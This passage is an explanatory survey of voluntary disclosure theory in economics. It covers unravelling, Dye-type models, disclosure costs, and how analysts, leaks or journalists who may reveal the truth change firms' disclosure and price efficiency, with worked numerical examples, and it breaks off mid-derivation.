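# Voluntary disclosure when a third party may reveal the truth

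## Why an informed party can gain by staying silent

Voluntary disclosure is the release of information by someone who is not required to release it. Economists model it as a game between a sender, who may have the information and decides whether to publish it, and a receiver, who draws inferences and acts on them. Usually the sender is the manager of a listed firm who wants a high share price, and the receivers are the investors who set that price. Often a financial analyst, a journalist, a rival, or an employee with access to the files could publish the same information. Economists study how that possibility changes the sender's decision.

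*No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) describes how GlaxoSmithKline withheld two internal studies of its diabetes drug, Avandia. In 2007 the New England Journal of Medicine published an outside study that found a higher risk of heart attack with Avandia than with alternative drugs. Prescriptions and the company's share price fell sharply. Four employees told the government about the internal studies, and in 2012 the company agreed to plead guilty and pay $3 billion in a settlement that covered its withholding of information about the drug's cardiovascular risk.

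Until an outsider published, investors had to price the company without knowing whether it was withholding bad news. Investors are often in that position, because much of what they learn about firms comes from what the firms choose to disclose. Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2020), in *The effect of exogenous information on voluntary disclosure and market quality*, cite an estimate that voluntary disclosures generate about 66% of the variance in share returns that comes from accounting information, compared with 22% for analysts' forecasts and 4% for filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

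### Unravelling

The theory assumes that disclosure is verifiable, so the sender can hide information but cannot lie about it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a diamond seller who states the weight of a stone. Anyone can weigh the stone afterwards, so the seller can guarantee the statement, and buyers treat a seller who refuses to do so as having said nothing. The seller can still be vague, for example by truthfully saying that a one-ounce diamond weighs at least half an ounce.

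Grossman showed that the owner of a bad product can't pass it off as average by saying nothing if buyers know that the seller knows the quality. Suppose a seller's box can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If the seller says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers always assume the worst quality consistent with the statement, so the seller does best to tell the whole truth.

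The same argument can start with those who have the best news and work down. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, imagines students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only those with 3.8 or more reveal their grades. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by revealing theirs. Once they do, the silent average drops to 2.45, and the students between 2.45 and 2.9 do better by revealing theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, stops only at the lowest average, 2.0.

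A short proof covers the general case. Let v be the firm's value, or the sender's best estimate of it, and let P0 be the no-disclosure price, which investors set when they have heard nothing. An informed sender discloses whenever v exceeds P0. Senders who stay silent therefore have values no higher than P0, and investors who understand this set P0 equal to the average of those values. But that average is lower than P0 unless every silent sender's value equals P0. P0 must therefore be the lowest possible value, and every sender with a higher value discloses.

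Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) derives the result for a "persuasion game", in which a salesman may report or conceal each piece of data about a product but may not misreport it. In equilibrium the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and the salesman discloses everything. Grossman had deliberately chosen a hard case, a monopolist who will never meet the customer again, and still found full disclosure. If the argument held everywhere, a law requiring disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying.

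The argument does not hold everywhere, since firms do withhold information. It holds only if receivers know that the sender has the information and disclosure is free. Milgrom pointed to the first condition himself. In his model, the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he described as an extreme form of verifiability. He suggested letting the amount of data the salesman has be random and unverifiable, but did not explore the idea.

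### When investors cannot tell ignorance from bad news

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as annual earnings forecasts, that would move the share price if released but would not change the firm's future earnings. One of his answers was that investors are unsure whether the manager knows anything. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed that answer into the field's standard model.

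The sender learns v with probability p and learns nothing with probability 1 − p. An informed sender can disclose v truthfully at no cost, but an uninformed sender cannot prove its ignorance. For example, a firm can publish a trial result, but it has no document showing that no result exists. Investors therefore cannot observe whether a silent sender is uninformed or is withholding v.

Whatever price investors attach to silence, an informed sender discloses when v is above that price and withholds when v is below it. Its strategy is a disclosure threshold, t. Write μ for the prior mean of v and F(t) for the probability that v lies below t. If investors expect the threshold t, the no-disclosure price is

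P0(t) = [(1 − p)·μ + p·F(t)·E(v | v < t)] / [(1 − p) + p·F(t)].

This is a weighted average. An uninformed sender is worth μ on average, and the weight on μ is the probability that a silent sender is uninformed. The remaining weight falls on the mean of the withheld values. In equilibrium a sender exactly at the threshold gets the same from speaking as from silence, so

t = P0(t).

Integration by parts turns this condition into (1 − p)(μ − t) = p·∫F(v)dv, where the integral runs from the lowest possible value up to t. As t rises, the left side falls and the right side grows, so the two are equal at exactly one value of t, which is below μ. A sender with average news always discloses it, because the possibility that a silent sender is withholding news lowers the price after silence below the average.

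An example with numbers helps. Let v be uniform on [0,1], so that μ = 1/2, F(t) = t and the mean of the values below t is t/2. The condition becomes p·t² + 2(1 − p)·t − (1 − p) = 0, and with s = √(1 − p) its positive solution is

t = s/(1 + s).

For p = 0.8, s is about 0.447 and t about 0.309. An informed sender discloses a value above 0.309 and withholds a lower one, receiving 0.309 instead. Senders are silent about 45% of the time, and in about 55% of those cases they are withholding information. A sender with v = 0.1 gains about 0.21 by staying silent. Uninformed senders lose, because they are worth 0.5 on average but also receive 0.309. The gains and losses cancel exactly. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) note in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* that investors in this type of game draw correct inferences, so the expected price equals the prior mean. Withholding therefore helps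 a sender who already has bad news, but does not raise the price a sender can expect before learning anything.

| Probability that the sender is informed (p) | Disclosure threshold (t) | Share of silences that hide something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.472 | 11% |
| 0.50 | 0.414 | 29% |
| 0.80 | 0.309 | 55% |
| 0.95 | 0.183 | 78% |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 90% |

As p approaches 1, the threshold slowly falls to zero and the unravelling result returns. Even when investors are 99% sure that the sender knows the value, informed senders with the lowest 9% of values still withhold them.

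### The minimum principle

Of all the thresholds that investors might expect, the equilibrium threshold gives the lowest no-disclosure price, which makes the model much easier to work with. In the uniform example with p = 0.8, this minimum price is 0.309, equal to the threshold itself. An expected threshold of 0.2 would give a price of 0.322, and one of 0.5 would give 0.333. If investors expected informed senders to disclose everything or nothing, the price would be 0.5.

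Raising the threshold t a little adds senders with values near t to the silent pool. If t is below the pool's current average, P0(t), these senders lower the average; if t is above it, they raise it. The average therefore falls while t is less than P0(t), reaches its minimum where the two are equal, and rises afterwards. DeMarzo and colleagues call this the minimum principle and trace it to Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*. They also see it as a generalisation of unravelling, since investors still interpret silence in the worst possible way, but now have to allow for senders who really know nothing.

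The principle also explains why t falls as p rises. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) separates the argument into two steps. First, if p rises while the threshold is held fixed, silence is more likely to reflect concealment, so the no-disclosure price drops at every interior threshold. Second, because the whole curve shifts down, so does its lowest point, which is the equilibrium. Anything else that makes a silent sender look more informed also lowers t and increases disclosure, and the reverse holds for anything that makes it look less informed.

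Smith shows that if v is normally distributed, the probability of disclosure depends on neither its mean nor its variance. If everyone knows that one firm is more profitable on average than another, its threshold is higher by exactly the difference in means. Greater uncertainty puts more firms below any given threshold under the mean, but it also makes the worst withheld news worse, which lowers the threshold by just enough to offset the first effect. In this model, therefore, profitability that investors could already see would not explain a finding that more profitable firms disclose more.

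The model fits best when investors can plausibly doubt that the firm knows something. Smith considers drug development a good match because outsiders cannot predict when trial results will arrive, and because a successful drug brings a monopoly, so the firm has little reason to fear that publication will help a competitor. Earnings guidance is a worse match, since it is hard to imagine a manager with no useful information about the firm's earnings.

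### When disclosure is costly

When investors are sure that the firm has the information, the usual explanation for silence is that disclosure is costly. Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 built the standard models. The cost, c, may be the expense of preparing and verifying the information, or it may be a proprietary cost, which is the harm to the firm when competitors also learn the information. Kartik and colleagues give the example of a drinks maker whose list of ingredients would reveal a secret recipe. Smith cites studies of firms that redact contracts they must file with the regulator, where the firms clearly know the information they are withholding.

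A sender who must pay c discloses only if v − c is at least the no-disclosure price, so the threshold is t = P0 + c. If every sender is informed, P0 is simply the average of the values below t, and the equilibrium condition is

t − c = E(v | v ≤ t).

For v uniform on [0,1], this gives t = 2c. If disclosure costs 0.1, the threshold is 0.2 and the no-disclosure price is 0.1. Firms worth between 0.1 and 0.2 stay silent even though the market undervalues them, because disclosure would cost more than it would add to their price. In Dye's model, by contrast, the market overvalues every firm that withholds. The minimum principle fails here too, since the threshold is above the no-disclosure price.

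The expected price is μ whether or not the firm plans to disclose, so on average the firm does not recover the cost of disclosing. It would therefore prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. Without that commitment, it will disclose once it has good news.

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, show that both explanations are cases of a single model in which the sender privately knows its own disclosure cost. If the cost is the same for everyone, the model becomes Jovanovic–Verrecchia. If it is zero for some senders and infinite for the rest, the model becomes Dye's, because a sender with nothing to disclose stays silent, as does one facing an infinite cost. They also show that unravelling can occur even when the cost is positive, contrary to a common belief. When extremely low values are common enough, the average value of silent senders can be more than c below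 any disclosure threshold, and then every sender discloses.

Their model addresses a weakness of simpler ones, which don't explain why managers volunteer so much bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues found a substantial number of negative surprises in a sample of managers' earnings forecasts, whereas classical models without random costs would rule them out. Their estimates suggest that disclosure costs are high on average and vary widely between firms. Smith lists other possible motives for disclosing bad news, including a reputation for candour and fear of lawsuits.

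### Adding a third party

None of these models includes a third party, like the medical journal, that may reveal the truth. Frenkel and colleagues added one to Dye's model as an analyst, but it could also be a newspaper, a supplier or a regulator. The order of moves is as follows.

1. With probability p, the sender privately learns v.
2. An informed sender decides whether to disclose v.
3. The third party learns v with a probability that may depend on whether the sender knows it. If the third party learns v, it publishes it.
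4. Investors revise their beliefs in the light of what the sender and the third party have published, or of the silence of both.
5. Investors set the price equal to the expected value, and the sender's payoff follows from the price.

The third party reveals v with probability g_I when the sender is informed and g_U when the sender is uninformed. When the two are equal, g stands for both. In Dye's model, both are zero. For a clinical trial, g_U is close to zero because an analyst is unlikely to learn the result before the firm that ran the trial. For news about market conditions or a coming regulation, g_U may be considerable, since an analyst can find out what the manager has missed. The silence ratio, m = (1 − g_U)/(1 − g_I), measures how strongly the third party's silence suggests that the sender is uninformed. If g_I = 0.5 and g_U = 0, then m = 2, so the third party is twice as likely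 to stay silent when the sender is uninformed as when the sender is informed. Frenkel and colleagues call m the "informed analyst ratio".

In this basic version, the third party has no aims of its own. It publishes good and bad news alike, and it learns exactly what the sender would have learned. Under these assumptions, it doesn't matter whether the third party moves before or after the sender. Once the third party has published v, the sender's own disclosure changes nothing, so the sender can decide as though the third party will stay silent.

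A chance of exposure can reduce the gain from withholding without eliminating it. If a journal will publish the bad result half the time, the firm keeps its inflated price only the other half, which halves its gain but does not turn it into a loss. Exposure may also bring a concealment penalty, K, in the form of a fine, a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. Marinovic and Varas describe concealment as risky for this reason, and Frenkel and colleagues call it natural to believe that a manager who stayed silent while an analyst reported may face accusations of hiding bad news. These two effects are why more analysts, more reporters and better protection for whistleblowers might be expected to make firms more forthcoming, but the price of a silent firm also depends on what investors infer when a third party publishes nothing.

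## Exposure without a penalty

In Frenkel and colleagues' model, the risk of exposure alone does not give a sender with bad news a reason to publish first, as a line of algebra shows.

An informed sender that discloses receives v. If it stays silent, it receives v with probability g_I, when the third party reveals the value, and P0 otherwise. Its expected payoff from silence is g_I·v + (1 − g_I)·P0, which exceeds v by

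(1 − g_I)·(P0 − v).

A higher g_I shrinks this gain but doesn't change its sign. Unless exposure is certain, the sender withholds values below P0 and discloses values above it, as in Dye's model without a third party. In the earlier example, v is uniform on [0,1] and p = 0.8. If the third party is equally likely to find v whether or not the firm knows it, P0 is still 0.309. A firm worth 0.1 then gains 0.209 from silence if the third party never reveals v, about 0.104 if it reveals v half the time, and about 0.002 if it does so 99 times in 100, so the firm withholds in all three cases.

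Kartik and colleagues obtain a similar result, which they call strategic irrelevance, for several senders who each hold a different piece of evidence about the same question. When messages cost nothing, each sender uses the same threshold it would use alone. Each sender wants its own message to leave the receiver with the most favourable belief possible, because the receiver then updates that belief using the other senders' evidence. That evidence changes the receiver's final belief, but it does not change which message is best for the sender.

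A small fine would wipe out a gain of 0.002, and Frenkel and colleagues also study a version in which exposure brings a litigation cost. Without that cost, the chance of exposure can affect the sender's decision only by changing P0, the price that investors pay when they have heard from nobody.

### What investors infer when nobody speaks

Investors who see no disclosure and no outside report know that one of two things has happened. Either the sender is uninformed and the third party found nothing, or the sender is withholding a value below t and the third party missed it. Weighting each possibility by its probability gives

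P0(t) = [(1 − p)(1 − g_U)·μ + p·F(t)(1 − g_I)·E(v | v < t)] / [(1 − p)(1 − g_U) + p·F(t)(1 − g_I)].

When g_I and g_U are both zero, this is the price in Dye's model. A higher g_I raises the price because the third party publishes the values of more firms with bad news, which removes them from the silent pool and raises the pool's average value. A higher g_U lowers the price because it removes uninformed firms, which are worth μ on average.

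Only the ratio of the two matters. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by 1 − g_U leaves

P0(t) = [(1 − p)·μ + (p/m)·F(t)·E(v | v < t)] / [(1 − p) + (p/m)·F(t)],

where m is the silence ratio, (1 − g_U)/(1 − g_I). Two very different third parties therefore have the same effect on disclosure if they have the same m. An energetic newspaper that finds most things and a sleepy one that finds almost nothing can leave a firm with exactly the same threshold.

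P0(t) is a weighted average of μ and the mean of the withheld values, which is lower than μ. The weight on μ is (1 − p)/[(1 − p) + (p/m)·F(t)]. This weight grows with m, so an increase in m raises P0(t) for every threshold strictly inside the range of values. By the minimum principle, the equilibrium threshold is the lowest point on the curve P0(t), so it rises and falls with m. More coverage therefore crowds out the sender's own disclosure exactly when it raises m, and crowds it in exactly when it lowers m, which is the central result of Frenkel and colleagues.

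If the level of m is above one, firms disclose less than they would with no third party. Whether *additional* coverage makes them disclose less depends on whether it raises or lowers m. Suppose leaks from informed firms have pushed m to 2, and a new trade paper starts reporting things that firms have missed, which brings m down to 1.2. In the running example, firms then lower their threshold from 0.366 to 0.324. This is crowding in, although they still disclose less than they would with no third party, when the threshold is 0.309.

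Frenkel and colleagues summarise the condition as whether coverage does more to uncover what the manager knows or what the manager doesn't know. This summary works well when g_I and g_U start out equal, but it can mislead otherwise, because the condition depends on the proportional fall in the probability that the third party stays silent. Suppose g_I rises from 0 to 0.10 and g_U from 0.80 to 0.85. The chance of discovery rises twice as much for informed firms, but the chance of third-party silence falls by 10% for them and by 25% for uninformed firms. So m falls and firms disclose more.

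### The same firm under different third parties

The uniform example shows how large these effects can be. Before taking the sender's own silence into account, investors can already learn something from the third party's silence. They revise the probability that the sender is informed from p to

p′ = p(1 − g_I) / [p(1 − g_I) + (1 − p)(1 − g_U)].

The odds p′/(1 − p′) equal p/(1 − p) divided by m. The problem is then Dye's with p′ in place of p, so for v uniform on [0,1] the threshold is t = s/(1 + s), where s = √(1 − p′).

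With p = 0.8, the odds that the sender is informed start at 4 to 1. If a third party reveals v half the time, whether or not the sender knows v, its silence is equally likely in both cases, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the threshold stays at 0.309.

Suppose instead that the information can come only from inside the firm, as when an employee passes a trial result to a reporter. If a leak reveals v half the time when the firm has it and never when it doesn't, then g_I = 0.5, g_U = 0 and m = 2. When nothing leaks, the odds that the firm has the information fall to 2 to 1, p′ is two thirds, and the threshold rises to 0.366. Investors reason that they might well have read about any bad news by now, so a firm worth 0.35, which would have disclosed before, now stays silent.

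The third party might instead never find v when the firm has found it, but find it half the time when the firm has not, so that g_I = 0 and g_U = 0.5. Its silence then counts against the firm, because the third party might have published v if the firm had been ignorant. The odds that the firm is informed double to 8 to 1, so p′ is eight ninths and the threshold falls to 0.25.

| Third party | g_I | g_U | m | p′ | t | Share of silences that hide something |
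|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.309 | 55% |
| Equally likely to find v in either case | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.309 | 55% |
| Leaks from informed firms | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.366 | 42% |
| Finds only what the firm does not know | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.250 | 67% |

In the leak case, firms withhold more as leaks become more likely. If 90% of what informed firms know leaks, the threshold is 0.458, and at 99% it is 0.495, just short of the prior mean. Firms then withhold nearly all below-average news, even though they expect investors to see it anyway. They gain very little by doing so. A firm worth 0.4 that faces a 90% chance of a leak gains about 0.006 from silence. The prediction therefore requires the penalty for exposure to be practically zero, and I would not expect it to hold where courts can punish withholding.

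Uninformed firms benefit from leaks too, because the price they receive when they stay silent rises from 0.309 to 0.366 when other firms' secrets may leak. They do worse when the third party specialises in what firms don't know. An uninformed firm that the third party overlooks then gets a price of only 0.25.

All of this assumes that the third party publishes whatever it finds. Frenkel and colleagues point out that an analyst can bias a forecast up or down without affecting the results, provided that the analyst always reports and investors can work back from the forecast to v. Selective reporting does affect the results. If a newspaper learns v half the time, whether or not the firm knows it, but prints it only when it is below 0.5, its silence is good news about v itself, and the threshold rises from 0.309 to 0.385. A magazine that prints only values above 0.5 lowers the threshold to 0.25.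 This helps to explain why Kartik and colleagues qualify strategic irrelevance by noting that senders with identical information do affect each other, even when messages are free. Such senders publish selectively, so investors can infer something from one sender's silence about what the other may be hiding.

### Where the outsider's information comes from

Whether coverage raises or lowers m depends on how outsiders get their information. Frenkel and colleagues analyze two possibilities, and both lead to crowding out.

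In the one they call private inquiry and leaks, an analyst has two routes to v. The outside route, such as industry data, works with probability r whether or not the manager is informed. The inside route works only if the manager has the information, and then with probability δ. This gives

g_U = r, g_I = r + (1 − r)·δ, and m = 1/(1 − δ).

The outside route drops out of m because it is equally likely to fail in both cases. With r = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, for example, g_U is 0.3 and g_I is 0.65, but m is 2 and the threshold is 0.366, as in the pure leak case. The effect of adding analysts therefore depends on whether they bring more leaks. Frenkel and colleagues assume that they do, and cite evidence that access to management remained an important source for analysts even after Regulation Fair Disclosure, the US rule against tipping off selected investors.

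This structure suits information that the firm produces itself, such as accounting figures and trial or drilling results, for which r is close to zero. A later paper, *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2024), treats research results and geological surveys the same way, though in its model investors can't tell whether an outside report is genuine.

The other possibility needs no leaks. With probability ω something happens that changes the firm's value, such as a competitor's decision or a new regulation. If it happens, the manager and the analyst each may or may not notice, independently of each other. The analyst notices with probability r, and the manager with probability p/ω, which makes the manager's overall chance of being informed p. If nothing happens, there is nothing for either to find. Then

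g_I = r, g_U = r·(ω − p)/(1 − p), and m = 1 + [(1 − ω)/(1 − p)]·[r/(1 − r)].

If the manager is informed, there was an event, and the analyst finds it with probability r. If the manager is uninformed, he may have missed an event or there may have been none, so the analyst is less likely to find one. The analyst's silence is therefore mild evidence that there was no event, which makes the manager's silence look more innocent. With p = 0.8, ω = 0.9 and r = 0.5, m is 1.5 and the threshold is 0.343. If there is always an event (ω = 1), m is 1 and coverage has no effect on disclosure.

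Independent discovery is a natural description of news about markets, competitors and regulation, which anyone may notice. It still produces crowding out, even though the news comes from outside the firm. Crowding in can't arise just because an analyst sometimes knows what the manager does not. Extra coverage must also reduce the chance that outsiders stay silent by a larger proportion when the manager is uninformed than when the manager is informed. University researchers might meet this condition if they tested a product because they had heard that its maker had not. Frenkel and colleagues consider both directions plausible for news about market conditions, but they take the evidence on analyst coverage to favour crowding out on average.

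### How much the public learns in total

If outsiders reveal more and firms reveal less, which is called crowding out, the public could end up knowing less. It also becomes difficult to define "more information" in this case. Crowding in avoids the problem because both sources publish more.

The strictest standard comes from the statistician David Blackwell. By this standard, one source of information is better than another if someone could reproduce the second by discarding or blurring some of what the first provides. Everyone then does at least as well with the first source, whatever decision they face. The table below applies this test to the running example by showing how often the public learns v, whether from the firm or the third party.

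| Value of v | No third party | Leaks (g_I = 0.5, g_U = 0) | Finds only what the firm does not know (g_I = 0, g_U = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| 0.25 to 0.309 | 0% | 40% | 90% |
| 0.309 to 0.366 | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| Above 0.366 | 80% | 80% | 90% |

In the last column, every value is more likely to become public than without a third party. Anyone could recreate the situation without a third party by discarding some of the reports at random, so the situation with one is more informative by Blackwell's standard. Leaks don't meet this standard because of the values between 0.309 and 0.366. Informed firms disclose these values when there are no leaks, but when leaks are possible the public learns them only if they leak. Someone who had bet that v lay between 0.31 and 0.36, and needed to know when the bet was won, would be better off without the leaks.

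In this example, leaks raise the overall probability that v becomes public from 55% to 65%. With a different distribution, leaks could lower that probability, if a great many firms had values between the old threshold and the new one and so stopped disclosing. The probability also doesn't measure how wrong the price is when v stays hidden.

Frenkel and colleagues therefore turn to price efficiency, which they define as higher when the expected squared difference between v and the price is smaller. They prove that more coverage always reduces this expected squared difference, even when it crowds out disclosure.

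A small increase in coverage affects the error in three ways. Most directly, the third party reveals some values that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and the error for those firms drops to zero. P0 also moves, but a small move has no first-order effect, because P0 is the average value of the silent firms and the average is the price that minimises their squared error. Finally, firms at the threshold stop disclosing. Since t = P0, investors price those firms almost correctly even when they say nothing, so their silence costs hardly any accuracy. Only the direct effect remains, and it is always an improvement:

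(1 − p)·Δg_U·E[(v − t)²] + p·Δg_I·F(t)·E[(v − t)² | v < t],

where Δg_U and Δg_I are the small increases in the two probabilities. Coverage can grow by many such small steps, and each one improves accuracy, so a large increase does as well.

In the leak example, the expected squared error falls from about 0.0318 to 0.0268. If firms had kept disclosing everything above 0.309, and investors had known it, the error would have been 0.02677 instead of 0.02679, so the drop in disclosure offsets only about half a percent of the improvement. The effect is small because the firms that stop disclosing are worth between 0.309 and 0.366, and a price of 0.366 is wrong by at most 0.057 for them. A leak about a firm worth 0.1 corrects an error of 0.266.

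Nearly three quarters of the improvement comes from better pricing of uninformed firms, whose silence investors now punish less. But the expected squared error grows for some firms that withhold information. The market previously overpriced a firm worth 0.25 by 0.059. Now a leak corrects the firm's price half the time, but otherwise the market overprices it by 0.116, so the expected squared error roughly doubles.

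Ispano had already found in *Persuasion and receiver's news* (2016) that a receiver gains from being more likely to have outside information. Frenkel and colleagues describe that model as a simplified version of theirs, with three possible firm values and one specific way for the outside information to arrive. Ispano did not address liquidity, which they take up next.

### Trading costs

Liquidity matters because researchers can measure it directly, whereas nobody observes v. The usual measure is the bid-ask spread, the gap between the price a dealer pays for a share and the higher price the dealer sells it for. Frenkel and colleagues add a round of trading after the disclosures, based on a 1985 model by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom. The firm has a project that will succeed or fail, and v is the probability of success. Some traders know the outcome, while others buy or sell for unrelated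 reasons, such as a need for cash. The dealer can't tell them apart, so the dealer sets a spread that covers the losses to informed traders.

Let y be the public's estimate of v when trading starts, and let k be the number of informed traders for each cash-driven trader on one side of the market. The dealer sells at (1 + k)y/(1 + ky) and buys at y/[1 + k(1 − y)]. With k = 1 and y = 0.5, the prices are 0.667 and 0.333, a spread of 0.333. At y = 0.1 the spread is only 0.129, because the project will probably fail, so inside knowledge of the outcome is worth less. The spread is widest when success and failure are equally likely, and it disappears when the outcome is certain.

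A truthful report can make trading more expensive. If everyone is silent and the price is 0.309, the spread is 0.289. If an analyst then reveals that the firm is worth 0.5, the spread widens to 0.333. The result for price efficiency does not by itself show that more analyst coverage lowers the *expected* spread, so Frenkel and colleagues need a separate proof.

The spread is a concave function of y. Revealing some values divides a pool of silent firms into revealed and unrevealed parts without changing the average estimate. Because of the concavity, the average spread across these parts is lower than the spread at their average y, so the expected spread falls. Firms near the threshold that retreat into silence again have no first-order effect, since the public's estimate of their value is almost the same whether they speak or not. In the leak example with k = 1, the expected spread falls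 from about 0.269 to 0.262, a drop of under 3%, compared with 16% for the squared pricing error.

The proof needs only smoothness and the arch shape. It would also work for any investor whose benefit from information depends only on the expected value, such as someone deciding whether to buy the firm at a fixed price. The person betting on a narrow range of values can still lose, because that bet depends on exactly where v lies.

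Trading does not alter the disclosure threshold in this model. Managers with values above P0 expect informed traders to push the price up even after silence, which makes silence more attractive than it would be without trading. But the expected price after silence stays below the manager's value v, so these managers still disclose, and a manager with v exactly at the threshold expects the same price either way. The trading stage is deliberately simple. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith observe that little existing theory addresses how investors' private information affects a firm's willingness to disclose.

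### A different mix of news

Third parties also change the balance of good and bad news. Firms publish their good news themselves, so coverage mainly adds bad news. In the running example, values below the average of 0.5 make up 28% of what the public learns without a third party and 39% with leaks. Frenkel and colleagues infer that news about firms with little coverage should be skewed towards good surprises, and that greater coverage should make it more symmetric. As support, they cite Acharya and colleagues, who reported more symmetric returns for larger firms. Larger firms attract more analysts and journalists, but they also differ from smaller ones in many other ways, so this is weak evidence for the mechanism.

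The same difference in what the two sources publish explains why total information rises here when it need not in other models. Frenkel and colleagues contrast their result with work by Paul Fischer and Phillip Stocken, in which better public information can discourage analysts from gathering their own and leave the public knowing less, because one source can replace the other. When an analyst publishes a firm's bad news, the firm cannot offset the added information by staying silent, since it would have withheld that news anyway.

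Frenkel and colleagues conclude that regulators should welcome anything that makes outside discovery more likely, provided it isn't too expensive. Their model takes as given how often firms and outsiders obtain information. If a firm responded to the threat of leaks by running fewer trials, p, the probability that it obtains information, would fall, and the proof would no longer guarantee that the public ended up better informed.

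## Disclosure costs, fines and damages

In the third-party models so far, disclosure is free and an exposed sender loses only its inflated price. A disclosure cost gives the sender a reason to wait and see whether someone else publishes v, while a penalty for exposure encourages it to publish first.

### The threshold with both costs

Suppose an informed sender pays c if it discloses v itself, and loses K if it stays silent and the third party reveals v. Disclosure gives it v − c. Silence gives it v − K with probability g_I and P0 otherwise, so the sender discloses when

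v − c ≥ g_I·(v − K) + (1 − g_I)·P0.

The two sides are equal at the threshold

t = P0(t) + (c − g_I·K)/(1 − g_I).

The formula does not appear in this form in any of the papers discussed here, but several of their models are special cases of it. If c and K are both zero, t = P0, as in the basic model of Frenkel and colleagues. If there is no third party, t = P0 + c, as in the models with a disclosure cost alone.

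The third party now affects the threshold in two ways. It still changes P0 through the silence ratio, m, and it also changes the last term, which measures how much the sender wants to avoid paying c or K. Setting g_I = g_U = g keeps m at one and isolates the second effect. The derivative of the last term with respect to g is then

(c − K)/(1 − g)².

More exposure therefore lowers the threshold exactly when K exceeds c, as long as P0(t) rises less than one for one with t, as it does in the uniform example. If v is going to come out anyway, the sender would rather have disclosed it than left it to the third party only when K exceeds c. The table shows the size of the effect when v is uniform on [0,1] and p = 0.8.

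| Disclosure cost (c) | Concealment penalty (K) | Chance of exposure (g) | Threshold (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | any | 0.309 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.218 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.418 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.544 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | any | 0.418 |

With a fine of 0.1, firms worth between 0.218 and 0.309 start to disclose. The fine is the same for every firm, but firms with worse news gain more from silence, so a firm worth 0.05 still prefers to risk the fine. To make every informed firm disclose when g = 0.5, the fine would have to be at least 0.5, or half the value of the best possible firm.

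Much smaller fines are enough to undo the crowding out that leaks cause. If leaks reveal half of what informed firms know and nothing else, the threshold without a fine is 0.366, and a fine of 0.059 brings it back to 0.309, its level without leaks. The fine needed falls to 0.017 when 90% of what informed firms know leaks, and to 0.002 when 99% does. Leaks therefore mainly crowd out disclosure of information that no rule obliges firms to publish, such as an early sales estimate.

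### Leaving the work to others

When disclosure is costly and exposure carries no penalty, firms free-ride on the third party. A firm that discloses pays c for certain, but its disclosure changes the price only if the third party would have stayed silent. The effective cost of changing the price is therefore c/(1 − g). With c = 0.1, the disclosure threshold rises from 0.418 without a third party to 0.458 at g = 0.25, 0.544 at g = 0.5 and 0.837 at g = 0.75. At g = 0.8 it reaches 1, and no firm discloses.

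Leaks with no penalty cannot push the disclosure threshold above the average value, because they affect it only by making silence a weaker sign of bad news. Free-riding can raise the threshold above the average, since a firm with good news may also prefer to let an analyst announce it. Kartik and colleagues study the same incentive among several senders who each bear the cost of their own messages.

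Free-riding also does more harm to public information when disclosure is costly. Frenkel and colleagues' proof that coverage always makes prices more accurate relies on the disclosure threshold, t, being equal to the price of a silent firm, P0, so that silence at the threshold hardly reduces accuracy. With a disclosure cost c, investors undervalue silent firms at the threshold by c/(1 − g), so prices become less accurate as soon as these firms stop disclosing.

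In the running example with c = 0.1, raising g from 0 to 0.5 still reduces the expected squared pricing error from 0.0321 to 0.0173. The error would have fallen to 0.0161 if firms had kept their old threshold, so free-riding removes about 7% of the improvement, compared with 0.5% in the earlier leak example.

The result can even reverse. Suppose every sender is informed, so that p = 1. With v uniform, the threshold is t = 2c/(1 − g), and the probability that v stays hidden is

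(1 − g)·t = 2c,

which does not depend on g. When c = 0.1, the public learns v 80% of the time whether there is no third party or one that reveals v half the time. But the hidden values now run from 0 to 0.4 instead of from 0 to 0.2, so investors' guesses are worse. The expected squared error is 2c³/[3(1 − g)²], which quadruples from about 0.0007 to 0.0027. Firms themselves benefit on average. Their expected price is still μ, and only 60% of them now pay the disclosure cost, down from 80%.

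All this assumes that the sender escapes the cost when someone else publishes. That is reasonable for the expense of preparing and auditing a forecast, but not for the harm that comes from rivals learning a secret. A drinks maker loses its advantage whether it publishes its recipe or a newspaper does. Silence then gives v − c with probability g_I, and the sender discloses when

v − c ≥ g_I·(v − c) + (1 − g_I)·P0,

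which simplifies to v − c ≥ P0. The threshold is t = P0 + c, and free-riding disappears. With c = 0.1 and m = 1, it stays at 0.418 however likely exposure is. If a firm faces both kinds of cost, only the part that it can avoid by waiting is divided by 1 − g_I. So the same newspaper could discourage disclosure in an industry where audits are the main cost and have no effect in one where competition is.

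### When exposure does not prove concealment

A fixed K assumes that people can tell whether the sender knew v. Often they can't. A journalist may prove that a drug is dangerous without proving that its maker knew. Frenkel and colleagues therefore let the penalty depend on the probability, b, that investors assign to the sender having been informed once the third party has published and the sender has not. By Bayes' rule,

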